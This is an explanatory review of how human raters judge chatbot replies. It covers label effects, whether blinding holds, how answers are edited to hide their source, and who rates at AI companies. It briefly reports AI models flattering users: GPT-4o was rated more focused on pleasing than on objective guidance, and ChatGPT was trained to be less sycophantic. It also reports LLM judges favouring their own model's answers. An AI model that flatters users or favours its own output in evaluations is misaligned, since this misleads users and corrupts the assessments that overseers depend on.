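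An average can also hide different reactions to the label. Todasco and Cesare found that participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI, while those with a high opinion showed no such reluctance. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found that disclosing AI writing assistance lowered quality ratings on average and made them vary more between readers, because some became highly critical while others were unaffected. On a panel of five clinicians, one person who strongly dislikes AI could account for most of the label effect.

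The effect of an AI label also depends on what raters are asked. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. When a note at the end attributed the article to ChatGPT, readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a 5-point scale, but they were no less likely to support the policy. In Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, labels also did not change how much policy messages persuaded more than 1,500 people. Raters usually judge the text itself, so the accuracy result is more relevant to them.

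Disclosure raised ratings in one study. In *GPT in the Loop*, Yang, Allen and colleagues had two junior analysts write research briefs for a consulting firm and then revise them with ChatGPT. Managers rated both versions. Managers who knew which version was which wanted to use about 13 percentage points more of the content in a client pitch, and this held for the briefs written without ChatGPT too.

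Both versions gained, so this is not evidence that managers like AI's work better. Managers who saw no labels thought that the analysts had used ChatGPT 77% of the time, for both versions, so accurate labels may have removed a suspicion about the human briefs. The managers may also have rewarded the analysts' openness. But only 27 of the 45 managers finished, and those who saw labels sat in a different classroom from the others, so the difference could have other causes.

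Raters' suspicion that AI wrote an answer affects how to interpret ratings without labels. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant difference between a human label and no label in late 2023, possibly because respondents assumed that a clinician had written the unlabelled replies. If raters now assume that AI wrote them, leaving out the label may no longer avoid the penalty of an AI label.

### Whether training protects raters

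*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain with 84 clinical psychology graduate students, who all had three to six months of internship experience. The students rated three transcripts of real therapy and three by a customised ChatGPT for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. When the source was hidden, they rated ChatGPT higher on all three criteria. The researchers then reversed the labels, and the students preferred the ChatGPT transcripts, which they believed were human. When they learned the true sources, they preferred the real therapists.

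The stated author therefore affected the students' ratings despite their having some clinical training, even on factual correctness, where training should help most. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the students were less affected than other people. They also rated the same six transcripts three times in the same order. By the last round they knew the researchers had misled them, and they may have wanted to side with their own profession.

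Fully qualified clinicians may react in a similar way. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated advice without knowing its source, then guessed who had written it. They gave higher ratings to advice they attributed to an expert. But they may have attributed advice to an expert because they already liked it, so this doesn't prove that the belief raised the ratings.

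Training might still protect raters from the label's influence on narrow questions. A psychiatrist can easily check whether a reply asks about a plan for suicide, but the label has more room to influence a rating of overall empathy. To test this, researchers would have to give clinicians and crowdworkers the same replies with randomly assigned labels and compare the label's effect on each question.

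None of these experiments tested the developer's own staff. People who work for an AI company probably think better of AI than the average crowdworker does, so they may mark answers down less for being labelled as AI, as the short-story readers with a high opinion of AI did. They might even favour replies labelled as their own chatbot's.

### When every answer comes from AI

Labels distort results most when a team compares AI with people, because only one side gets the AI label. If the team compares two chatbots and tells raters that AI wrote every reply, an equal penalty on each reply doesn't affect the comparison. The penalty could still lower a chatbot's score below the company's minimum for release.

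The label preserves the ranking only if it lowers each chatbot's ratings by about the same amount, and it may not. Across the 990 evaluations analysed in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), disclosure lowered ratings of trustworthiness and caring most for social and interpersonal writing. A chatbot that expresses a lot of sympathy might therefore lose more than one that gives plain instructions, and fall behind it in the ranking.

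Putting the same label on every answer can also make good and bad answers look more alike. The Debrief describes a 2026 experiment in which 433 people judged social media posts about health and other topics. A notice that AI had generated a post made true posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible. If raters react to chatbot replies the same way, a label would make it harder to tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one.

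The direct test is to randomly tell some raters that AI wrote every reply and tell the others nothing about authorship, then check whether the gap between the chatbots' ratings differs between the two groups. The change in the gap has twice the standard error of the average label effect, so a team needs four times as many ratings to measure it equally well. If ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.0, the team would need about 1,400 to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 points, and about 12,500 for a change of 0.1. A small test that finds no significant change is therefore weak evidence that the label doesn't affect the ranking.

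Naming the individual systems is riskier than telling raters that everything comes from AI, because each system's reputation can affect how raters judge its answers. The evidence so far comes from language models acting as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false names shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points, enough to reverse rankings completely. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from true names on judges of medical answers. These judges favoured their own model's answers even without names, and showing the names reduced that preference by about 8%. Hiding the names takes almost no effort, so a team has little reason to take the risk with human raters either.

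### Bias or fair judgement

Many researchers call the penalty a bias because the text stays the same. That argument is convincing when the question is only about the text. For example, whether a reply asks about a suicide plan doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Accuracy is less simple, because raters often can't check it. Suppose a crowdworker believes that doctors' advice on doses is right 95% of the time and chatbots' advice 85% of the time. If the crowdworker can't check a particular dose, it is reasonable to trust the advice less when it comes from a chatbot. A doctor who can check the dose doesn't need the label. The label is a sensible guide for a patient deciding whether to take the advice, but it causes error in an evaluation, because the team wants to find out how often its chatbot is right and the crowdworker's rating only reflects what they already believed.

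When a counsellor writes "I'm so sorry you're going through this", the words can express concern, and the counsellor has spent time on the person who wrote in. In Raj, Berg and Seamans's creative writing experiments, the penalty was associated with readers finding AI's work less authentic. Readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* mentioned a loss of sincerity and effort. A chatbot does put less time into a reply, but whether that should lower its score for care or sincerity depends on whether the team wants to measure the wording or what the reply means to the person who receives it.

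Literary scholars have a similar disagreement. Haverals and Martin note that some hold that the author should be irrelevant to a text's meaning, while research on reading suggests that people rely on what they think the author intended. A reader who relies on intention has a reason to judge the same poem differently when no person meant anything by it.

Accountability is another reason to care about the source. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* discusses a philosophical argument that empathic wording is separate from the responsibilities of a clinical relationship. A doctor who recommends waiting a week can follow up, and must answer for the advice if it is wrong. If a patient feels less cared for when the same words come from a chatbot, the reason may be that no one is there to follow up or answer for the advice.

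People's choices also suggest that they value more than the wording. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the preference described in its title. A prejudice about quality alone wouldn't explain this, because people who rated AI's empathy higher should then have chosen it. They may want something from a person that a rating of the text doesn't capture.

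But raters don't always seem to be thinking about sincerity. Festor and colleagues asked them whether the author of the relationship advice seemed to feel similar emotions to the person receiving it. With the AI label, the score for GPT-4's advice fell only from 3.34 to 3.23, which was not significant. It should have fallen sharply if raters were reasoning about what a machine can feel, so they were probably rating how emotional the text sounded.

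In earlier work that Festor and colleagues describe, Rubin and colleagues did find that people saw less emotional empathy in a response when they believed it came from AI. Rubin and colleagues' participants had shared their own emotional experience and were waiting for a reply, while Festor and colleagues' participants read advice meant for someone else. Sincerity may matter more to the person who asked for help. If so, crowdworkers who read other people's conversations would underestimate how much users mind that a reply comes from a chatbot.

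The team can measure the quality of the advice separately from users' reactions to it. Clinicians who aren't told the source can judge whether the advice is safe and whether the reply missed a warning sign. The team can then show the reply, truthfully labeled, to people who resemble the users and ask whether they would want it from a chatbot and whether they would act on it. Users normally know the company's product is a chatbot, so for these last two questions, ratings that include the label's effect are more realistic.

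## Whether raters who are not told can guess

Withholding the source prevents a label effect only if raters don't work out the source for themselves. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found that crowdworkers mostly couldn't tell. They had 780 Mechanical Turk workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes, some by people and some by an OpenAI model, and judge whether a person or a machine had written each one. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

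The workers often looked for the wrong clues. They commented on spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as on meaning, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Some took formal writing as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine. Whichever model they were judging, they answered "definitely" human or machine about half the time, so they were just as confident when they were less accurate.

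Brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3's texts slightly, to 52% with written advice on what to look for, 53% with three practice pairs, and 55% with three single practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation. Only the single practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement, and only when all kinds of text were combined. The single practice texts also made workers more confident, and they chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine in about 65% of their answers.

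The near-chance result probably doesn't apply to current chatbots. GPT-3 was prompted with three human examples, which made it more likely to copy their style. Chatbots tend to answer in their own style, which many raters now know from using them.

### Evaluators who recognised ChatGPT

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), doctors recognised ChatGPT 3.5's answers almost every time. The study used 70 real queries to a drug information centre at Hannover Medical School, which advises hospital staff on medication. Three doctors compared ChatGPT's answer to each query with a physician's. The researchers labelled the answers only A and B and deleted sentences in which ChatGPT identified itself as AI. The three doctors still picked out ChatGPT's answer for 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 queries. A doctor with one year of experience did about as well as a specialist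 with 23 years.

The evaluators may have recognized ChatGPT's answers by their length, since they had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. They may also have recognized them by their mistakes, such as one answer that described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The evaluators found false information in 33 to 56% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 6 to 17% of the physicians'.

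The evaluators gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and ChatGPT's a median of 2. All three evaluators co-wrote the paper, which acknowledges that recognising ChatGPT may have led them to confirm what they expected. But labels changed ratings by less than 0.4 points on 5-point scales in the medical experiments described earlier, so recognition is unlikely to explain most of a three-point gap, although people with a stake in the result might react more strongly than those participants did.

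Matching the length of the answers didn't stop a rater from identifying most of ChatGPT's in *Doctor AI?*, a pilot study by Moore, Magnante and colleagues (2024). Three clinical neuropsychologists and ChatGPT 3.5 answered five questions that older patients and their families often ask, mostly about memory and dementia. The researchers told ChatGPT to use the average number of words in the clinicians' answers. A fourth neuropsychologist then tried to pick the AI's answer out of the four, and was right for four of the five questions. Someone guessing at random would do that well about 1.6% of the time.

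This rater thought that one of ChatGPT's answers didn't sound like a trained professional's. The rater thought others contained "internet information" and unnecessary detail, were slightly too general, or relied on online resources that patients might struggle to use. On the remaining question, a clinician's answer apparently misled the rater by beginning with "yes", which seemed unlike a clinician.

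Yet the same rater gave ChatGPT the highest average score, 4.6 out of 5, while the clinicians averaged between 3.9 and 4.3. With one rater and five questions, the scores are weak evidence of who gives better advice, but they show that a rater can recognise AI answers and still rate them highly.

### Advice that raters recognised and preferred

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, found the same combination in a larger study. They took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, excluding posts about crises and self-harm. For each post, they used the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5.

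The 161 raters came from Prolific and worked in teaching, recruitment, human resources, therapy, personal training or similar fields. The paper calls them experts but says they may not technically be experts. They fall somewhere between crowdworkers and domain experts. The study had no separate lay group, so it can't show whether experience in giving advice helps people recognise AI.

Each rater judged the four replies to each of two posts without knowing that AI had written any of them. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored higher than the two Reddit comments on effectiveness, clarity, support, fit to the person's situation and willingness to seek advice from the same source again. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 on these qualities but seemed more eager to please. Raters also ranked both models above the Reddit comments, by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit.

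Three of the researchers later rated replies to 20 newer posts, which GPT-4o could not have seen in training. Their averages on the same 7-point scale show a similar pattern:

| Statement | Highly rated comment | Top comment | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.07 | 4.73 | 5.98 |
| Tailored to the person | 4.20 | 5.00 | 5.92 |
| Would seek advice from this source again | 3.80 | 4.67 | 6.33 |
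| More focused on pleasing than on objective guidance | 3.28 | 3.45 | 5.03 |

These three raters had worked on the study, so they probably knew GPT-4o's style well.

After scoring and ranking the replies, the main study's 161 raters saw all eight again and marked any they thought were by AI. They flagged about one in five of the human comments, but flagged both models' replies far more often, and GPT-4o's more often than GPT-5's. Some replies were easy to recognise. The top Reddit comment to a 31-year-old who felt lost but enjoyed fitness was 22 words long and suggested becoming a fitness instructor. GPT-4o's reply was more than 200 words long, with five numbered steps under bold headings.

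So the model that raters recognised as AI more often also got the better ratings. Recognition may still have had an effect, because GPT-4o's lead might have been larger if nobody had suspected AI. Some raters may also not have thought about the source until the researchers asked.

In a second experiment, 49 similar raters judged replies that AI had edited, some originally written by GPT-4o and some taken from Reddit. They flagged the GPT-4o versions as AI about a quarter of the time and the Reddit versions less often. They least often flagged Reddit comments that AI had revised using suggestions from the first group of raters, but these comments came last in both rankings.

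### Testing whether blinding held

To find out whether raters recognised the chatbot, a team can ask them to guess after they have finished all their ratings. If it asks earlier, they may start looking for AI in the remaining replies. The team should show each reply again and ask raters whether a person or AI wrote it, how sure they are, and why they think so.

The team then has to compare the guesses with chance. Chance is 50% when raters know that one of two answers is by AI, and 25% when one of four is. If raters can flag as many replies as they like, the share of AI replies they catch is misleading on its own, because someone who flags everything catches them all. The team should instead compare how often raters flag replies from each source. The two rates would be about the same if blinding held, so raters who flag 60% of the chatbot's replies and 20% of the counsellors' can partly tell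 them apart.

A small panel can't show convincingly that blinding worked. Suppose five clinicians each guess the source of 20 replies, half of them written by a chatbot. Even if all 100 guesses are independent, random guessing will often get anywhere from 40 to 60% correct. A result of 58% is therefore consistent with chance, but also with clinicians recognising a fair number of replies.

Raters' confidence helps to explain their accuracy. They could reach 60% by recognising a fifth of the replies with certainty and guessing the rest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6), or by having a vague feeling about all of them. If the guesses they are sure of are nearly always right and the others are right half the time, the first explanation is more likely, and the team can look for what made those replies recognisable. But confidence is useful only when it tracks accuracy, which it didn't among Clark and colleagues'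 crowdworkers.

The team can also compare the ratings of replies that raters guessed were written by a person with those they guessed were written by AI. Suppose the chatbot's replies average 4.1 when raters think a person wrote them and 3.7 when they think AI did. Suspecting AI may have led raters to score the replies 0.4 points lower. But the chatbot's worst replies may also be the easiest to recognise. For example, a reply that calls insulin a painkiller might make raters suspect AI, and it would deserve a low rating whoever wrote it.

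Comparing different raters' scores for the same reply deals with that problem, but the rating may still have influenced the guess. This may also have happened with the clinicians who guessed which advice an expert had written. So a correct guess doesn't prove that the rater's belief changed the rating.

If a small experiment with randomly assigned labels finds that an AI label lowers ratings by 0.3 points, the team can estimate how much its raters' guesses might have distorted the comparison with counsellors. If raters suspect that AI wrote 60% of the chatbot's replies and 20% of the counsellors', the chatbot loses 0.18 points and the counsellors 0.06, so the gap between them shifts by 0.12. This assumes that suspicion affects ratings as much as an explicit label does, which probably overstates the effect of suspicion. A shift of that size hardly matters if the chatbot leads by 0.5 points,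 but it could fully explain a deficit of 0.1. If raters can identify the source of every reply, as they nearly did in Hannover, blinding may protect the ratings no better than truthful labels would.

### Hiding the clues and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to remove statements such as "I am an AI". *MedBot vs RealDoc*, a study of answers about rare diseases, instead dropped four answers in which a model had identified itself. Either approach can remove something that matters on a sensitive topic. In the earlier study of mental health replies, for example, psychiatrist C would have scored a reply lower for boundaries if it had not included a reminder that it came from an AI.

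Formatting is another clue. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Dysphonia Patient Education* removed all text formatting from AI answers about voice problems, and *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis* describes giving every answer the same font and size. Using the same font doesn't make answers harder to use, but removing lists and headings can. Someone in a panic may follow four numbered steps more easily than a paragraph.

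Leaving the formatting in place can make ratings hard to interpret too. Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, showed doctors unedited answers about a heart disease without telling them that one of each pair was by AI. In a published example, the cardiologist wrote two paragraphs and the custom chatbot wrote six numbered points. Doctors preferred the chatbot's answer more than 80% of the time. The list may have made the answer more useful or only made it look more thorough, and it may also have revealed the source.

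Matching length has a similar problem. If the team cuts a 186-word answer to 77 words, it may remove padding or a necessary warning. If it tells the chatbot to write 77 words, it is no longer testing the answers that users receive. A team can instead leave the lengths alone and check whether the result depends on them. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, where 149 physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was longer. Longer answers may be more complete, so this doesn't prove that the physicians were biased. Checking the effect of length also doesn't hide the source of the answers.

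Rewriting every answer in a common style hides more clues but changes more of what raters are judging. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated four answers to each question, three by AI and one by a human researcher, all similar in layout, length and language style. The physicians knew that one of the four was human but not which. They scored the human answers higher for clarity, but those scores partly reflect how the researchers standardised the answers. In an earlier stage, the same physicians had themselves questioned the AI tools, and their median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 both times. The two stages used different questions, so the equal medians don't show that blinding made no difference.

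If a model does the rewriting, it may also improve the weaker answers. In the second experiment by Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, a model told to make minimal edits still expanded the 22-word fitness suggestion to more than 100 words, adding a starter task and a crisis line. Edited Reddit comments scored higher for effectiveness, clarity and support than the originals had in the first experiment, though the two experiments used different raters and different competing answers. A team that rewrote its counsellors' replies this way would be comparing its chatbot with the model's versions of those replies rather than with the counsellors' own work.

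When raters compare AI systems, citations can reveal the vendor, because each system tends to cite different sources in a different style. Feng and colleagues therefore randomly assigned about two-thirds of the physicians to see answers without citations and the rest to see them with citations, and used the ratings made without citations for their main analysis. But they still asked the physicians who saw no citations which answer had more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify. Some answers named a guideline in the text, but much of the evidence for both questions was missing. Physicians agreed least about verifiability, with a weighted kappa of 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for the other qualities. The 0.09 covers both groups, so the missing citations may be only part of the reason.

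OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities when citations were hidden, and the results were similar when they were shown. Its lead was smaller among physicians who didn't have an OpenEvidence account. Users may have recognised its answers or preferred the kind of answer they were used to, and hiding citations wouldn't prevent either. OpenEvidence also recruited the physicians and ran the survey, though the authors were not affiliated with it.

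The team could use the same random split for any of these edits, showing some raters the original replies and others the edited ones. If both groups rank the chatbot and the counsellors in the same order, the clues the edit removed probably didn't decide the result. If the order changes, the team has to consider what else the edit removed. Clinicians can still judge whether a reply asks about a suicide plan after its layout has changed, but raters should judge warmth and clarity from the reply as the user would see it.

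## Who rates answers at AI companies

AI companies publish little about the people who rate their models' answers. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few company announcements, leaked documents and surveys of workers. The raters in these sources range from psychiatrists to people who earn about $15 an hour.

### OpenAI's clinicians

More than 170 clinicians took part in OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations. They came from its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Between them, the clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies, analysed those replies in more depth and gave general advice. OpenAI also had outside experts review its definitions of good and bad replies.

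So only some of the 170 clinicians rated replies, and OpenAI doesn't say how many in its announcement. If 20 did most of the rating, the results depend mostly on their standards, however many others gave advice. OpenAI also doesn't say who chose the conversations, what it paid the clinicians, how many of them rated each reply or whether they knew which model had written it. Whether they knew the model may matter most, because a clinician who had spent months helping to improve GPT-5 might have expected its replies to be better.

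The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, but this weakens OpenAI's main result less than it might seem, because random mistakes make an improvement look smaller. If each clinician mislabeled 15% of replies at random, in both directions, two clinicians would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. They would record a true fall in undesired replies from 50% to 20% as a fall from 50% to 29%, a reduction of 42% instead of 60%. A shared preference for the new model would make the improvement look larger, and couldn't be detected from the agreement rate.

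OpenAI reports only the relative reduction the clinicians found, not the underlying rates. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 60% to 29% or from 10% to 5%, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot would treat those differently.

OpenAI also scored the new model automatically, and those scores improved more than the clinicians' ratings did:

| Topic | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Fall in non-compliant replies, scored automatically |
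|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

The two columns have different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the earlier GPT-5 to 15 August and the new one to 3 October. Because the baselines differ, an outsider can't tell whether the automatic grader was more lenient than the clinicians unless both grade the same replies.

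### Professionals in GDPval

OpenAI published much more about its raters for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models do professional work in 44 occupations. OpenAI hired professionals to write tasks based on their own jobs. They needed at least four years' experience, had 14 on average, and had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

Other professionals in the same occupation graded the work. They read the task and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main results cover 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times and three professionals graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

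Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but left the style and content unchanged, and they acknowledge that graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first, with graders judging 47.6% of its work to be as good as or better than the human professional's. Any bias the graders had towards OpenAI was too small to put an OpenAI model first. But the graders were contracted experts, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI's employees would have graded the same work.

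When a professional preferred a human's work to GPT-5's, Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals judge how bad GPT-5's failure was. In 23% of these ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 3%, they called the failure catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. A simple win rate counts a catastrophic failure the same as a minor one, so a team testing replies to people in distress should ask its clinicians how serious each failure is, as well as which reply is better.

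Expert grading is expensive. A professional's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages. They also trained an automatic grader, but still recommend human grading. The automatic grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Others have used GDPval without professional graders, so a GDPval score may not involve any expert's judgement of the model's work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare the models' work with the experts'. In a check, Gemini and two other small models agreed with one another 72 to 77% of the time. That is as high as the agreement among professional graders, but it doesn't show that the models agree with professionals.

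### Contractors who read real conversations

Companies also collect ratings in bulk to improve their chatbots. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents to describe how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. OpenAI uses this work partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

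The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. Some conversations contain other sensitive details, and some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal information. In its description of that model, OpenAI warns that the model can miss some details.

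Cox also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI didn't answer until after the story came out, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, but only for users who have switched on a setting, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Constantin adds that under a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, a company's duty to inform people doesn't depend on whether the recipient of their data can identify them.

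These reports support the claim that people judge ChatGPT's answers, but they don't establish that those people are experts in what they read. The instructions cover general qualities, such as understanding what the user wants and replying accurately, clearly and warmly, and require contractors to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns. But contractors can only escalate dangers they notice, and untrained raters in several of the earlier experiments overlooked problems that experts saw.

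Real conversations give raters context that invented ones often lack. Physicians disagreed more about HealthBench answers when important context was missing, and a memory summary can supply some of that context. Removing personal details protects the user but may make the reply harder to judge. For example, a rater who can't see which country the user lives in can't check whether the chatbot gave the right crisis line.

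### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two said this had happened to colleagues. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter.

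Mercor, a company that had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's 2026 summary of the story. According to an internal document, the people who check contractors' work should look for an overall pattern rather than use AI detection software, because the software is unreliable. Other warning signs include repetitive wording and very fast work.

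These checks catch AI-written critiques better than AI-chosen scores, because a score of 4 out of 5 looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. The dismissals show that companies enforce the rule, but not how many people break it without being caught.

When a contractor copies a chatbot's verdict, the company records a model's judgement as a person's. The team can't detect this from the agreement rate. Suppose two raters normally agree 75% of the time, but would agree 95% of the time if both consulted the same chatbot. If 30% of raters consult it, both raters in a random pair will have done so 9% of the time. Overall agreement would rise to about 77%, and the team might think its raters had become slightly more careful. The chatbot might also rate replies written in its own style more highly.

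Cox interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and claimed to pick answers at random or deliberately choose the worst one. This person doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right for averages. If honest raters choose the better of two replies 80% of the time and 2% of raters always choose the worse one, the overall share of choices for the better reply falls only to 78.4%.

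Sabotage does more damage when each reply has only one rater, because no other rating can offset the bad one. If several people rate the same replies, methods such as Dawid-Skene can identify a rater whose answers are random or consistently reversed. Cox's evidence is one anonymous person's account, so it doesn't establish how common sabotage is. But it shows why a company can't rely on credentials alone, since an expert can also choose the worst answer on purpose.

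### Pay, time and training

The most detailed survey of these workers in the United States comes from organisations that campaign on their behalf. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) also lists its parent union, the Communications Workers of America, as a partner in the report.

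The union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and it recruited participants through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The sample also includes search raters, writers and other data workers, so the percentages aren't specific to chatbot raters.

Participants earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half thought the estimate was often too short for accurate work. And 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

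The last two findings bear most directly on the quality of ratings. A rater without enough time may judge a reply by its tone and layout, because checking its advice takes longer. Poor training can also lead many raters to make the same errors, because they all have to guess what a vague instruction means. But participants were describing their own work, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't test how accurate that work was.

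Josh Dzieza, a journalist who doesn't share the union's interest, found similar pressure when he interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge (published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Almost all of those who worked for Mercor described growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. One retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help.

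Another worker switched off the timer while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when a task took too long. The company's records would understate how long careful work takes, and managers who relied on them might shorten the time limit further. Data companies told Dzieza that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI.

Contracted experts can earn far more than the workers in the union's survey. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and above for specialists, but describes the work as precarious. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, less than one hour's pay at those specialist rates, so most contractors must earn much less per hour or work little on a typical day.

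How a company pays raters can also affect their ratings. A journalist interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* earned more by completing more tasks, and had to compete for them. Raters paid this way earn less when they spend longer on a difficult reply. A team that wants careful judgements should pay by the hour, and time a few clinicians on real examples before it sets a time limit.

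### Distressing material

Raters who work on sensitive topics may spend hours reading about suicide or abuse. Most of the evidence on how such material affects workers comes from content moderators and image labellers. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) quotes Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan worker who described spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes without mental health support.

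*Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by Germany's development agency GIZ, links repeated exposure to violent or abusive material with anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. It found that workers had very little access to suitable support, and that confidentiality agreements routinely prevented them from reporting harm. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025) also describes precarious conditions. Several of its authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, so they know the work first-hand but also have an interest in changing it.

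Reading a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user may do less harm than looking at photographs of a corpse, but a rater in the United States may also have little help. Only 23% of the participants in the union's survey had health insurance through their employer.

Distress can also reduce the quality of ratings. Raters who find a conversation upsetting may skim or skip it, and the most upsetting conversations are often those in which a bad reply would do the most damage. A team should let raters skip a conversation without losing pay, but record which ones they skip and send those to someone else. Otherwise the average would leave out some of the most serious cases. Five clinicians may be better prepared than crowdworkers for such material, but each would have to read much more of it.

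### What raters know about the work

Most of these raters know they are judging AI output. The contractors on Project Lily even know the replies come from ChatGPT. GDPval's graders are an exception, because they compared unlabeled human and AI work.

Many raters don't know whose model they are judging. Dzieza found that managers usually called the customer "the client" and gave projects code names. Workers who discovered the client's identity could not tell anyone, even colleagues. One worker, Katya, rated conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. On an earlier project, nobody had told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

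A company can tell raters what product it is building without revealing its name. Withholding the name probably improves the ratings, but withholding the product's purpose can make them worse, because raters then have to guess it. For example, a frank reply about self-harm might suit a tool for clinicians but not a homework helper for teenagers. Raters may also object to some uses of their work, though whether research rules give them any right to know about those uses depends partly on whether they count as research participants.

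### Reasons to use internal experts

Confidentiality is one reason for a company to have its own experts rate sensitive conversations. If five staff clinicians rate conversations about suicide, far fewer people see them than if hundreds of contractors do. The company can also require its staff to work on secure computers. A contractor who pasted a user's conversation into another company's chatbot for help would leak it. Dzieza's retail expert used a chatbot this way with her own draft questions.

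Companies don't always keep personal data from contractors, though. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what its contractors see but lets them use certain personal information on projects about personalising its AI. Users also may not want anyone, including employees, to read their chats.

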